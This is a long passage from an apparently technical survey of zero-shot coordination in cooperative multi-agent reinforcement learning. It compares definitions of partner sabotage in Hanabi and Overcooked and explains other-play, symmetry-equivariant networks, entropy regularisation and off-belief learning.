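The three exceptions suggest that Cui and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the agents sabotage every game outside self-play. Rank Bot averages between about 5 and 12 points with the other repulsers, none of which had learned to sabotage, so a score of 10 is normal for a mismatched partner that isn't sabotaging. Still, the low scores of the other pairs show that sabotage usually spreads well beyond the training partner. In the lamp example, Bob likewise names the wrong animal for anyone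 who leaves the lamp off, whether or not they belong to μ.

### Four accounts of sabotage

Researchers have used four accounts of sabotage. In one, Cui and colleagues count sabotage by judging each action on its own against what the agent could know at the time. This makes the count easy to apply in Hanabi, where the rules determine exactly which cards could be playable.

Sarkar and colleagues describe sabotage as acting in bad faith after a failed handshake. An agent that acts in good faith keeps trying to earn reward no matter who its partner appears to be. An observer can identify bad faith only by comparing how the agent plays with its own partner and with a stranger.

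Lauffer and colleagues use the term self-sabotage for cases where an added training objective makes an agent act against its own incentive in the underlying game. In a cooperative game, that incentive is the shared reward. To exclude such behaviour, they require the agent's policy as a whole to be a best response to at least one possible partner policy, meaning that no other policy would earn more with that partner.

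Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, measure sabotage by how often games end early. They consider sabotage hard to define in complex games, so they used a simple one in which two moving points have to meet at any of four checkpoints. Leaving the area ends the game. They trained eight agents with LIPO and paired each with those before it in the population. On average, the agents ended 59 per cent of these games early. The second and third agents ended all of theirs early, even though there were enough checkpoints for each of them to have its own.

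The LIPO agents in this experiment averaged only 2.12 in self-play, compared with 30.67 for agents trained by a method that also uses mixed-play, a technique meant to prevent sabotage. Some of the early endings may therefore have come from poor control. The rate of early endings doesn't show whether an agent left on purpose or had never learned to stay inside.

### The best-response constraint

Lauffer and colleagues explain their constraint with a game between a learner, who chooses a row, and an adversary, who chooses a column. The adversary's training objective is to make the learner's reward as low as possible, although the game itself pays both players the same. Action E always yields −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the other pairs fit their argument:

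| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a constraint, the adversary always plays E. The learner then receives −1 whether it plays A, B or a mixture, so it cannot improve.

The constraint rules out E. If the learner plays A with probability p, C earns p on average and D earns 1 − p. At least one of them earns 0.5 or more, so E is never a best response. The adversary can still undermine a learner that always plays A by choosing D, which the constraint allows because D is the best response to a partner who plays B. This teaches the learner to play B more often. The only stable outcome is for the learner to play A and B equally often, which guarantees an average of 0.5 whether the adversary chooses C or D.

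However, a training pool that includes a saboteur can still be useful. Loo and colleagues trained general Overcooked agents with partners from different methods, then tested them with three pools of unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with LIPO partners served an average of 5.66 dishes, while those trained with partners from the mixed-play method served 5.11. They did not report how often the LIPO partners sabotaged in these kitchens, so the result does not show that sabotage is harmless. But it is consistent with Charakorn and colleagues' expectation that a learner can benefit from partners that would treat an unfamiliar agent badly.

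### Hard cases

The four accounts disagree about agents whose behaviour is harmful but whose reasons are unclear:

| Case | Knowingly bad plays | Bad faith after a handshake | Best-response constraint | Early endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur who plays unhinted cards blindly | Missed | Caught | Can be missed | Caught |
| Clumsy beginner | Sometimes counted | Not counted | Rejected | Often counted |
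| Honest but incompatible convention | Not counted | Not counted | Accepted | Often counted |

In the Hanabi experiment, the agents trained against Color Bot had the lowest count, 1.14 sabotages per game, because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. Cui and colleagues found that these agents also played cards they had received no hints about. The strict definition of sabotage does not count this blind play, because the card might have been playable.

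At the start of the game, 15 of the 50 cards are 1s, so a blind play succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. If the odds stayed the same, a player would lose all three lives after about four blind plays. A saboteur could therefore end the game quickly with a sabotage count of zero. Comparing its games with different partners would expose it, because it averages nearly 24 points in self-play and could not do so if it played this way there too.

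A beginner who forgets a hint may play a card that the hint had shown to be unplayable. The Hanabi count includes this as sabotage because it depends on what the player has been told, not on what they remember or intend. Comparing play across partners also helps distinguish beginners from saboteurs here, since a beginner makes such mistakes with everyone, while a saboteur makes them mainly with strangers.

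The best-response constraint excludes the beginner for a different reason. A chef who takes one unnecessary step before each delivery may be a pleasant and useful partner, but if the delay means the team delivers one fewer dish with any partner, the chef is not a best response to anyone. This is not self-sabotage under Lauffer and colleagues' definition, because no added objective caused the mistake. Their constraint is therefore stricter than their definition here, and would exclude many ordinary people from a pool of training partners.

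Honest but incompatible conventions are the biggest problem with using the rate of early endings to measure sabotage. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested with human Hanabi players ended most of its games early, although nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. The rate also misses sabotage that does not end the game, such as blocking the plate dispenser in Cramped Room. The other accounts handle the honest case well, because a Bob who uses the opposite lamp code makes the best guess he can from what he knows and is a best response to the Alice he trained with.

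An agent can treat a stranger differently from its own partner without acting in bad faith. Suppose Bob realises that his partner uses an unknown code, and bails for half a point instead of guessing. Bailing is the sensible choice given what he knows. His change of behaviour is sabotage only if he can tell from his own information that the new action is bad for the team. Conversely, in the matrix game with actions C and D, choosing D is sabotage by that standard even though there is no handshake to fail.

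### Gaps in the best-response constraint

The Bob who uses the lamp as a password passes the best-response test. His own Alice always turns the lamp on, and he earns 5 with her, the most anyone can. He names the wrong animal when the lamp is off, but this does not lower his score with her because she never leaves it off. With any other Alice who leaves the lamp off, he acts against his own incentive. He therefore fits Lauffer and colleagues' definition of self-sabotage while satisfying the constraint meant to exclude it.

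*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that a teammate can be a best response to one partner and still sabotage in states that partner never visits. Lauffer and colleagues' training algorithm partly addresses this by adding a small amount of cooperative practice with the partners the agent will later meet, though the formal constraint does not require it.

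A further gap, added here as an illustration and not taken from the papers, involves partners with whom nothing can earn reward. Suppose the learner in the earlier matrix game gains an action F that yields −1 whatever the adversary does:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the partner always plays F, every column, including E, earns −1. E is therefore a best response, and the constraint no longer excludes it. Requiring the partner to be rational in the same sense would not help, because F is also a best response to E.

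The same thing can happen in the Overcooked benchmark. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, if one chef never moves, the other cannot serve a dish whatever it does. Every policy is therefore a best response to the motionless chef, including one that blocks every partner who tries to cook.

By the same reasoning, both gaps would close under a stronger condition, which requires the policy to be a best response to a partner who takes every available action with at least a small probability. Alice would then occasionally leave the lamp off, and Bob would lose reward by naming the wrong animal. A partner who usually played F would occasionally play A or B, so E would no longer be as good as C or D. In a long game, however, some situations might be so rare that training would never sample them.

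Wang and colleagues propose instead that a teammate must remain competent in the states the learner reaches during training, meaning that some partner could still earn a good score with it from those states. The teammate may score badly with the learner, which they consider desirable because it shows that the teammate knows a convention the learner has yet to learn. The Bob with the password fails this condition because once he sees an unlit lamp, he names the wrong animal, and no partner can recover the lost reward.

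They also apply the word sabotage to the training objective rather than the agent's behaviour. An objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in states it reaches with the learner. They tested this in a five-step game where either player can choose an action that ends the game with a reward of −1. One objective rewarded teammates for the gap between the learner's score and the best score possible with that teammate, measured only from the start of the game. Teammates trained on this objective chose the game-ending action with probability close to 1 in over a third of the game's 341 possible situations.

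Wang and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen. The robot cooks well, but if its partner comes too close, it stops for the rest of the episode and blocks the way. Its engineers may have trained it to put safety first, or it may have learned to stop from an objective that rewarded low scores with a learner. The robot behaves the same in both cases, but only the second objective encourages sabotage. A tester who receives the robot without its training history can measure how much reward is lost when it stops, but cannot tell which objective produced this behavior.

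## Other-play and training that respects symmetry

Nothing in the cat-and-dog game favours one lamp code over the other. Swapping cats and dogs throughout the game turns each code into its opposite and leaves the game unchanged. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses such swaps during training to steer agents away from codes that a stranger could not guess.

### Symmetries

A symmetry of a Dec-POMDP is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged. Write φ for the relabelling, P for the transition function, O for the observation function and R for the reward. For every combination of states s and s′, joint action a and observation o, a symmetry satisfies:

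P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

It must also preserve the probability of each starting state. Relabelling a policy gives a new policy φ(π), which does under the new labels what π did under the old ones:

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

In the cat-and-dog game, one symmetry swaps cats and dogs, both in what the players see and in what Bob guesses, and leaves the lamp unchanged. It turns the plan "on for cats" into "on for dogs", but it does not change the plan in which Alice removes the barrier and Bob names the pet he sees. A policy that stays the same under every symmetry is called symmetry-equivariant, and any other policy breaks a symmetry.

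In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them. The ranks are not interchangeable, because each stack has to run from 1 to 5.

### The other-play objective

Self-play maximises J(π, π). Other-play relabels the partner's policy with a symmetry drawn at random from the set Φ of all symmetries, and maximises the expected return:

J_OP(π) = E_φ∼Φ [J(π, φ(π))]

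For a lamp code, half the draws give the partner the same code and half give it the opposite, so the value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Bailing is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 5. Other-play therefore favors removing the barrier, while self-play does not, because a lamp code is worth 10 when both agents share it.

Hu and colleagues showed that a small addition to ordinary self-play training is enough to optimise this objective:

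1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each player independently.
2. It relabels everything a player observes before passing it to that player's policy.
3. It translates the chosen action back into the game's own labels, and the game continues as usual.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the relabelled history and the ordinary reward.

In Hanabi, Alice might see red cards as blue while Bob sees them as green. If both players had the same relabelling, training would be no different from self-play. Because their relabellings are independent, a hint that Alice sees as "blue" can appear to Bob as any of the five colours, so they cannot agree that blue in particular means "discard your first card".

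### The lever game

The reward lost to this robustness is easy to calculate in the ten-lever game. Nine levers give a reward of 1 if both players pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9 if both pull it.

| Choice | Self-play | Cross-play between independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same lever that pays 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| A random lever among those nine | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A random lever among all ten | 0.099 | 0.099 |
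| Always the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first row, an independent run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine levers, so two runs match with probability 1/9. Other-play creates the same odds during training by applying a random symmetry, which can move the partner's choice to any of the nine, but no symmetry moves the 0.9 lever. Over 30 seeds, Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 with partners from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with partners from other runs.

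### Results in Hanabi

In the 2020 experiments, Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, the method whose agents had averaged only 2.52 in cross-play. They also tried an auxiliary task in which each agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained twelve agents with each combination.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
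| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores. However, the auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than other-play alone did, perhaps because it encourages agents to rely on grounded information. With other-play, agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, but those with larger networks developed different strategies and scored lower.

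For a 2021 comparison, Hu and colleagues trained five other-play agents with a newer network and the auxiliary task. The agents averaged 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. With three players, the cross-play score was 17.36.

In their 2020 work, Hu and colleagues also ran a small test with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with the published self-play agent, knowing nothing about how either had been trained. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so that neither agent benefited from easier cards. The researchers also alternated which agent came first.

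People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. If the agents were equally good, a result this favourable to other-play would have a probability of about 0.004.

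The difference is large for such a small sample, but other-play may not account for all of it, because only one agent represented each method and the two came from different training set-ups. A hand-written agent that Eger and colleagues designed in 2017 to play well with people had already averaged about 15.

### Conventions that survive relabelling

Other-play stops agents from giving each colour its own meaning, but they can still give all colour hints the same arbitrary meaning. One of the 2020 agents used every colour hint to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Renaming the colours does not affect this convention, so using it does not lower the agents' score under the other-play objective.

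The 2021 agents, by contrast, all used rank hints to point out playable cards. Rank Bot, one of the repulsers in the sabotage experiments, came from these runs. The other-play agents averaged 22.81 with Rank Bot, but only 4.05 with Color Bot, which has a similar convention based on colour, and 8.55 with Clone Bot, which imitates human games. Much of their success with each other therefore depended on a shared preference for rank hints, which other-play does not require.

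A trivial change to the game can also remove its symmetries. Suppose that 51 per cent of the pets in the cat-and-dog game are cats, and that turning the lamp on reduces the reward by 0.01. Swapping the pets now changes the odds, and swapping the lamp's settings changes the rewards. No useful symmetry remains, so other-play becomes ordinary self-play. The two codes give average rewards of 9.9949 and 9.9951, so a chance habit early in training could still lead a team to either one.

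The designer also has to supply the symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, but Treutlein and colleagues note that finding symmetries in general is equivalent to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. In OvercookedV2 the symmetries differ between kitchen layouts, so Gessler and colleagues had to choose which ingredients to relabel in each one.

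### When several policies are optimal

Hu and colleagues argued that if every designer uses other-play, no designer can do better by switching to another rule. Treutlein and colleagues found that this argument assumes a single best policy, and built a two-round lever game that has more than one best policy. In each round, both players choose between the same two levers, and they earn 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose.

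The players cannot single out a lever at first, so they choose at random and average 0. If they happen to match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again, because the symmetries here include exchanging the players and the policy therefore cannot assign one of them to switch.

Both versions earn 0.5 in total, the maximum possible under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every success in the first round leads to a failure in the second, and the total is −0.5. If half the training runs learn each version, the average in cross-play is 0.

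Treutlein and colleagues turned their test with randomly relabelled copies into the label-free coordination game to compare learning rules precisely. The players in this game are the designers, and their strategies are learning rules. The evaluation translates the trained teams back into the original labels before it combines agents from different designers. The label-free coordination problem is to find the rule that gives the highest expected return when every designer uses it. Other-play does not solve this problem if it sometimes learns to repeat and sometimes to switch.

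Their remedy is a shared tie-breaking function. Each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one this function scores highest. The function must not depend on labels, so it first renumbers the actions in each game record by order of appearance. The first action becomes 0, the next new action becomes 1, and so on. Pulling the same lever twice then gives the same record whichever lever it was. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each record into a number, and the policy's score is the average of these numbers over many games.

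Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function solves the label-free problem, and that no designer can gain by being the only one to abandon it. In their experiments, choosing among up to 32 policies brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum.

Treutlein and colleagues still considered the remedy unsatisfactory, because the designers have to share an arbitrary function. Repeating a successful choice might be a natural way to break the tie in the two-round game, but another of their games has no natural tie-breaker. One player in that game has an extra task in the last round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. The best other-play policies use this difference to decide who changes levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random, since the extra task is no reason for one player rather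 than the other to change levers. But choosing at random earns less, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem can learn it.

They also suggested that incompatible optimal policies could explain why SAD with other-play scored over eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. The auxiliary task reduced this gap to two points without changing which policies score highest, so the way training searches among good policies also matters.

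### Weak scores in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues trained ten other-play teams on each OvercookedV2 layout. The last column repeats the ordinary self-play teams' cross-play scores for comparison.

| Layout | Other-play, self-play score | Other-play, cross-play score | Ordinary training, cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 122 | 4 | −55 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 121 | −9 | −12 |
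| Test-Time Protocol Formation Simple | 121 | −3 | −81 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide | 175 | −11 | −30 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 149 | 47 | 36 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 162 | 62 | 40 |

Other-play removes most of the heavy losses, but in four of the six kitchens the chefs still score about as much as they would by doing nothing. A good solution was available in the Grounded Coordination layouts, which have a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty, much like removing the barrier.

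One possible cause is that the relabelling leaves two opposite conventions intact. If there are two possible ingredients, a chef can signal the recipe by placing either the wanted ingredient or the unwanted one on the counter. Renaming the ingredients changes neither rule, yet chefs who follow different rules will cook the wrong soup. The scores alone are not enough to confirm that this happened.

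In 2026, Chirra and colleagues got better results on these layouts by having four language models write policies as code. All four reached inter-seed cross-play scores of at least 120 in every layout.

### Building symmetry into the network

Other-play encourages a network to treat symmetric situations alike but does not guarantee it. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, enforced it directly. For a network ψ, an input x and a group G of symmetries, they compute

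S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ψ(gx)

where the sum runs over every symmetry g in G. In Hanabi, this means recolouring the history in several ways, running the network on each version, translating the outputs back to the original colours and averaging them. Recolouring the original input only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the output changes colours in exactly the same way.

This averaging also works on agents that are already trained. Using all 120 colour permutations would have taken a lot of compute, so Muglich and colleagues used groups of five or ten. The table gives cross-play scores for the group of ten.

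| Agents | Original | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

A fully equivariant network would not change, so the gain for the other-play agents means their training had left some asymmetry. The evidence for the last gain is weaker, with a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10.

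An equivariant policy can still be bad, since choosing every action at random is equivariant. In the lever game, averaging an agent that always pulls one of the nine equal levers would produce an agent that picks among those nine at random. That agent would earn only 0.11 on average with a copy of itself, because averaging after training cannot make it switch to the 0.9 lever.

### Learning a wider class of symmetries

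In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) remove the need for a list of symmetries. They look for relabellings that turn the best self-play policies into other equally good policies, even if the relabelling changes the game itself. To prevent arbitrary behaviour in rarely visited situations, they consider only policies that try every action at least occasionally and favour those with higher expected returns.

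In one example from Muglich and colleagues, two players receive the same total reward by matching on either of two actions, but one match gives the reward immediately and the other gives it a step later. Exchanging the actions turns one optimal convention into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry, but it is not a symmetry of the Dec-POMDP because it changes when the reward arrives. Their method learns approximate symmetries of this kind from experience and uses them in the other-play objective. They report better zero-shot coordination than with the symmetries of the Dec-POMDP.

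The set of relabellings has to be a compromise between too few and too many. With no relabellings, other-play is the same as self-play. If the relabellings could turn a good policy into any other policy, the agent would be preparing for a partner who acts at random. Even with a well-chosen set, two optimal policies may still clash if no relabelling in the set turns one into the other.

### Strong entropy regularisation

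Forkel and colleagues found that a common training setting can produce symmetric policies without any list of symmetries. Many learning algorithms reward randomness in an agent's choices to keep it exploring. They measure this randomness by the entropy H, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. At each update, the policy moves in the direction

∇J(π) + α E[Σ γᵗ ∇H(π(· | τₜ))]

where ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase and α is the entropy coefficient. In the cat-and-dog game, the entropy term pulls Alice's chance lamp habit back towards 50 per cent, and if α is large enough, the habit fades instead of growing into a code.

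Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold above which training always leads to the same joint policy, whatever the starting point, and that this policy is symmetry-equivariant. The theorem applies to a policy stored as a table, with a separate adjustable number for each action after each history and a softmax that turns these numbers into probabilities. It does not cover neural networks, and it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy training with ordinary steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present it as a conjecture.

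High entropy makes the trained policy too random to play well, so after training the researchers make it greedy, meaning that it always takes its most probable action. This preserves the symmetry. It can also raise the score considerably, because once training converges, the most probable action is the one with the highest expected return given how the agents play during training.

The theorem does not extend to the related maximum-entropy objective, which also rewards an agent for reaching situations where it can act randomly later. Suppose two players must match on one of two equivalent choices to reach a round with ten equally worthless actions. A higher entropy coefficient then gives them more reason to break the symmetry by agreeing on one choice.

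In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents with α = 0.05 and measured 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in inter-seed cross-play. Chirra and colleagues later tested four high-entropy agents from this work and measured 24.48 and 24.43. With α = 0.01, the cross-play score had been only about 15.5. The improvement is larger still in games with more players, where the low-entropy agents had almost always failed:

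| Players | α | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

These scores also depend on another setting, λ, which controls how far training relies on a learned estimate of future rewards instead of the rewards that actually follow. Errors in that estimate can favour one convention over another. With α still at 0.05, Forkel and colleagues measured 24.48 in cross-play with λ = 0.9 but 16.18 with λ = 0.8. The low-entropy results also vary. A separate set of runs with α = 0.01 and λ = 0.9 averaged 22.78. Each figure comes from only four training runs, so it is uncertain how much entropy alone helps.

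### When the required entropy costs too much

Some good policies need a partner who acts reliably, and high entropy during training makes partners unreliable. Forkel and colleagues showed this in a version of the cat-and-dog game where Bob earns 1 for bailing. When removing the barrier costs 3, entropy coefficients between 8.1 and 8.5 lead to the best symmetric policy, which earns 7. When it costs 8, the best symmetric policy is still to remove the barrier, which earns 2, but with coefficients above the threshold Alice learns to bail for 1.

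Their formula for the final policy explains the difference. At α = 8.1, a Bob who can see the pet names it correctly only about 71 per cent of the time, and his choices earn about 6.7 on average. Subtracting 3 for the barrier leaves the team with 3.7, which is better than bailing, but subtracting 8 leaves it with a loss of 1.3. Making Bob greedy after training would fix his mistakes, but by then Alice has learned to bail. The researchers found a similar limit in the cooperative card game Yokai.

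They also give a game in which two players earn 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. High-entropy training makes the first two actions equally likely and the third less likely. Under the greedy policy, each player then chooses at random between the first two, and they earn 1.5 on average, although they would earn 2 by always choosing the third.

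The same reasoning applies to the lever game. When both players choose almost at random, choosing a lever with a reward of 1 earns about 0.1 on average, while choosing the lever with a reward of 0.9 earns about 0.09. Above the threshold, the greedy policy therefore picks among the nine equal levers and earns 0.11 in cross-play, whereas other-play earns 0.9.

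## Off-belief learning

Other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries, and it doesn't prevent conventions that relabelling leaves unchanged, such as using every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses both problems by changing how agents interpret their partners' actions.

The method uses two policies. The designer fixes the first, π₀, before training, and in the basic version π₀ chooses every action at random. Training finds the second, π₁. At each decision, an agent following π₁ takes the action that would be best if all players had followed π₀ up to now and would follow π₁ from now on.

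The earlier moves were not random, but pretending they were is useful because a random player's choices have no hidden meaning. An agent that treats past moves as random learns from a hint only what the rules guarantee, but it can still count on its partner to use that information sensibly later.

### Values under a false past

Since the value of continuing from a history depends on the policy that led there, off-belief learning can take the past from one policy and the future from another. Hu and colleagues call the result a counterfactual value:

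V_π₀→π₁(τᵢ) = E_τ∼B_π₀ [V_π₁(τ)]

Here B_π₀ is the belief that an agent with history τᵢ would hold if everybody had followed π₀, and V_π₁(τ) is the expected return from the full record τ if everybody follows π₁ afterwards. The value of a single action a has the same form:

Q_π₀→π₁(a | τᵢ) = E_τ∼B_π₀ [R(s, a) + V_π₁(τ′)]

where s is the current state, R is the reward function and τ′ is the record after the action. A softmax then turns these values into probabilities:

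π₁(a | τᵢ) = exp(Q_π₀→π₁(a | τᵢ) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q_π₀→π₁(b | τᵢ) / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. At a high temperature, the policy is nearly random. As T approaches zero, it always takes the best action, choosing evenly among actions that tie.

If π₀ is random, B_π₀ becomes what Hu and colleagues call the grounded belief:

B_G(τ | τᵢ) = P(τ) Πₜ P(oₜ | τ) / Σ_τ′ P(τ′) Πₜ P(oₜ | τ′)

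P(τ) is the probability of a record under the rules of the game, and P(oₜ | τ) is the probability of the agent's observation at step t given that record. The formula has no term for the probability that the partner would choose each action. For a Hanabi player who has been told that a card is green and sees no other green cards, the grounded belief gives the 30 per cent chance of a playable card calculated earlier, whatever the partner meant by the hint. An optimal grounded policy takes the best action under this belief at every step, on the assumption that every player will keep doing so.

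### The cat-and-dog game solved

With a random π₀, we can solve the cat-and-dog game by starting with Bob, who moves last. If he sees the lamp on, he puts the chance of a cat at one half, because a random Alice lights it as often for dogs as for cats. Guessing earns 0 on average and bailing earns 0.5, so he bails. The same holds when the lamp is off. If the barrier is gone, he sees the animal, names it and earns 10.

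Alice knows the animal and expects Bob to respond in this way. Using the lamp earns 0.5, because he will bail. Bailing herself earns 1. Removing the barrier loses 5 but lets Bob earn 10, for a net gain of 5, so she removes it. At a temperature of 1 she would do so about 97 per cent of the time, approaching 100 per cent as the temperature falls.

Hayler and colleagues describe removing the barrier as the optimal policy for zero-shot coordination in this game. Hu and colleagues trained agents in ten independent runs, and the agents learned this policy in every run. Every pairing of an Alice with a Bob earned 5.

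Alice's expectation that Bob will play competently distinguishes off-belief learning from a cognitive hierarchy, a model of human reasoning from behavioural economics. In that model, level 0 acts at random and each higher level plays the best response to the levels below it, so a level-1 Alice expects Bob's next move to be random.

| Alice's choice | Expected reward in off-belief learning | Expected reward with a random Bob |
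|---|---|---|
| Uses the lamp | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Removes the barrier | 5 | −4.83 |
| Bails | 1 | 1 |

A random Bob doesn't use the information that Alice gives up reward to provide, so the level-1 Alice bails. Hu and colleagues' trained agents also bailed at level 1, and at higher levels they went straight to arbitrary lamp codes and never tried the barrier.

The second result is odd. A level-1 Bob, who best responds to a random Alice, should name any animal he can see and bail when he sees only the lamp. A level-2 Alice who responds only to this Bob should therefore remove the barrier. The agents may have skipped this step because training used a mix of lower levels or because the learned policies contained errors. Even when computed exactly, however, a cognitive hierarchy can need as many levels as the game has moves before its agents play well, while off-belief learning plans the whole future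 at level 1.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hu and colleagues proved four theorems about turn-based games of limited length. The first is that, for any starting policy π₀ and any temperature above zero, there is exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the last decisions, as the solution of the cat-and-dog game did, with later decisions determining earlier ones. This works because an agent's history only grows, so no history can recur, and the value of an action depends on π₁ only at later histories.

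Self-play has no such order, because Bob's best reply to the lamp depends on how Alice uses it, and her best use of it depends on his reply. Two opposite codes can therefore both be stable. Off-belief learning avoids this circularity because Bob's belief depends only on π₀, which does not change while Alice learns. The softmax handles ties, whereas a rule that picked the best action would need an arbitrary way to choose between equally good actions, and two designers might choose differently.

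If they compute the policy exactly, independent designers who use the same π₀ and T will therefore arrive at the same policy and score as well in cross-play as in self-play. Experiments have mostly compared training runs of a single program, although real designers would write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found that differences between implementations did not harm other-play, but they left the question open for off-belief learning.

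The second theorem is that π₁ earns at least as much in self-play as π₀, apart from a small loss caused by the softmax:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max T/e

where t_max is the maximum number of steps and e ≈ 2.718. The loss disappears as T approaches zero. The constant in this bound is slightly too small, however. When Bob sees only the lamp, his three actions are worth 0, 0 and 0.5. At T = 0.4, the softmax earns about 0.32 on average, which is 0.18 less than bailing, whereas T/e is only 0.15. Replacing T/e with T ln N, where N is the number of available actions, repairs the proof without changing its conclusion.

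The third theorem shows that if the method is repeated, with each π₁ serving as the next π₀, and the policy stops changing, that policy is approximately a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means that no player could gain more than a small amount by being the only one to change policy, even in situations that normal play never reaches. Such an equilibrium need not be the best available. In the cat-and-dog game, a level-1 Alice who occasionally uses the lamp does so equally often for cats and dogs, so the level-2 Bob still learns nothing from it, and the team keeps earning 5 although 10 is possible.

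According to the fourth theorem, π₁ becomes an optimal grounded policy as T approaches zero, provided that π₀ ignores private information. A partner following such a π₀ would be equally likely to take a given action in every hidden state that fits the history, so the action's probability cancels out of the belief. Any π₀ that ignores private information therefore gives the same result, and the designers do not have to agree on a particular one.

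In Hanabi, a random player does not quite meet this condition. A hint must identify at least one card, so a hand with fewer colours and ranks allows fewer legal hints, and a random partner is more likely to give each one. The choice of hint therefore reveals a little about the rest of the hand. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured this effect in simulated games. Plays failed between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted, which is too little to matter much.

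### Learning from imagined hands

An exact calculation is impossible in a game as large as Hanabi. One alternative is to let the players act at random up to some step, follow π₁ from there, and learn only about that step. With a table of values this converges to the right policy, but random players almost never reach the positions that good players reach. Hu and colleagues therefore used a version with a learned belief model:

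1. Players following π₀ generate many games, and a network learns to predict the hidden state from one player's history. In Hanabi, the only hidden information needed is the player's own hand, which the network predicts card by card from the oldest to the newest.
2. Players following the current π₁ start a real game, and the player whose turn it is chooses an action.
3. The program draws an imagined hand from the belief model and applies the same action to this imagined state. The player's history fits both states.
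4. It simulates the partner's reply, which the current π₁ chooses from what the partner would see in the imagined state.
5. It calculates a learning target from this fictitious transition, then returns to the real game, where the real action takes effect.

The target is

r′ₜ + γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ² max_a Q(a | τ′ₜ₊₂)

This is the same target as in self-play, except that the primes mark imagined rewards and histories instead of real ones.

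Suppose Alice names a colour only when the card is playable. In self-play, Bob plays the card and scores every time, so he learns to trust the hint. In off-belief learning, the program redraws his hand before it evaluates the play. If he sees no other green cards, the redrawn card is a green 1 in only three cases out of ten, and the other seven plays lose a life. Bob's estimate of the play's value therefore reflects only the literal meaning of the hint, so Alice's habit brings no extra reward and training does not reinforce it.

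The redrawn hands have to determine the learning target. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary agents trained with the grounded belief only as an extra input would still develop conventions, and the input would lose its meaning.

### How well Hanabi can go without conventions

Level 1, trained with a random π₀, averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. These scores show how well two players can do using only literal information.

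These agents' play fits the theory. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. For roughly another 28 per cent they knew only the rank, but the card was usually safe whatever its colour. For example, a 3 that must be red or green is safe to play when both of those stacks stand at 2. The agents also gave so many hints that they ran short of tokens. Late in the game they sometimes played a card they knew nothing about, but they stopped when they had one life left, so a blind play can be a reasonable gamble rather than sabotage.

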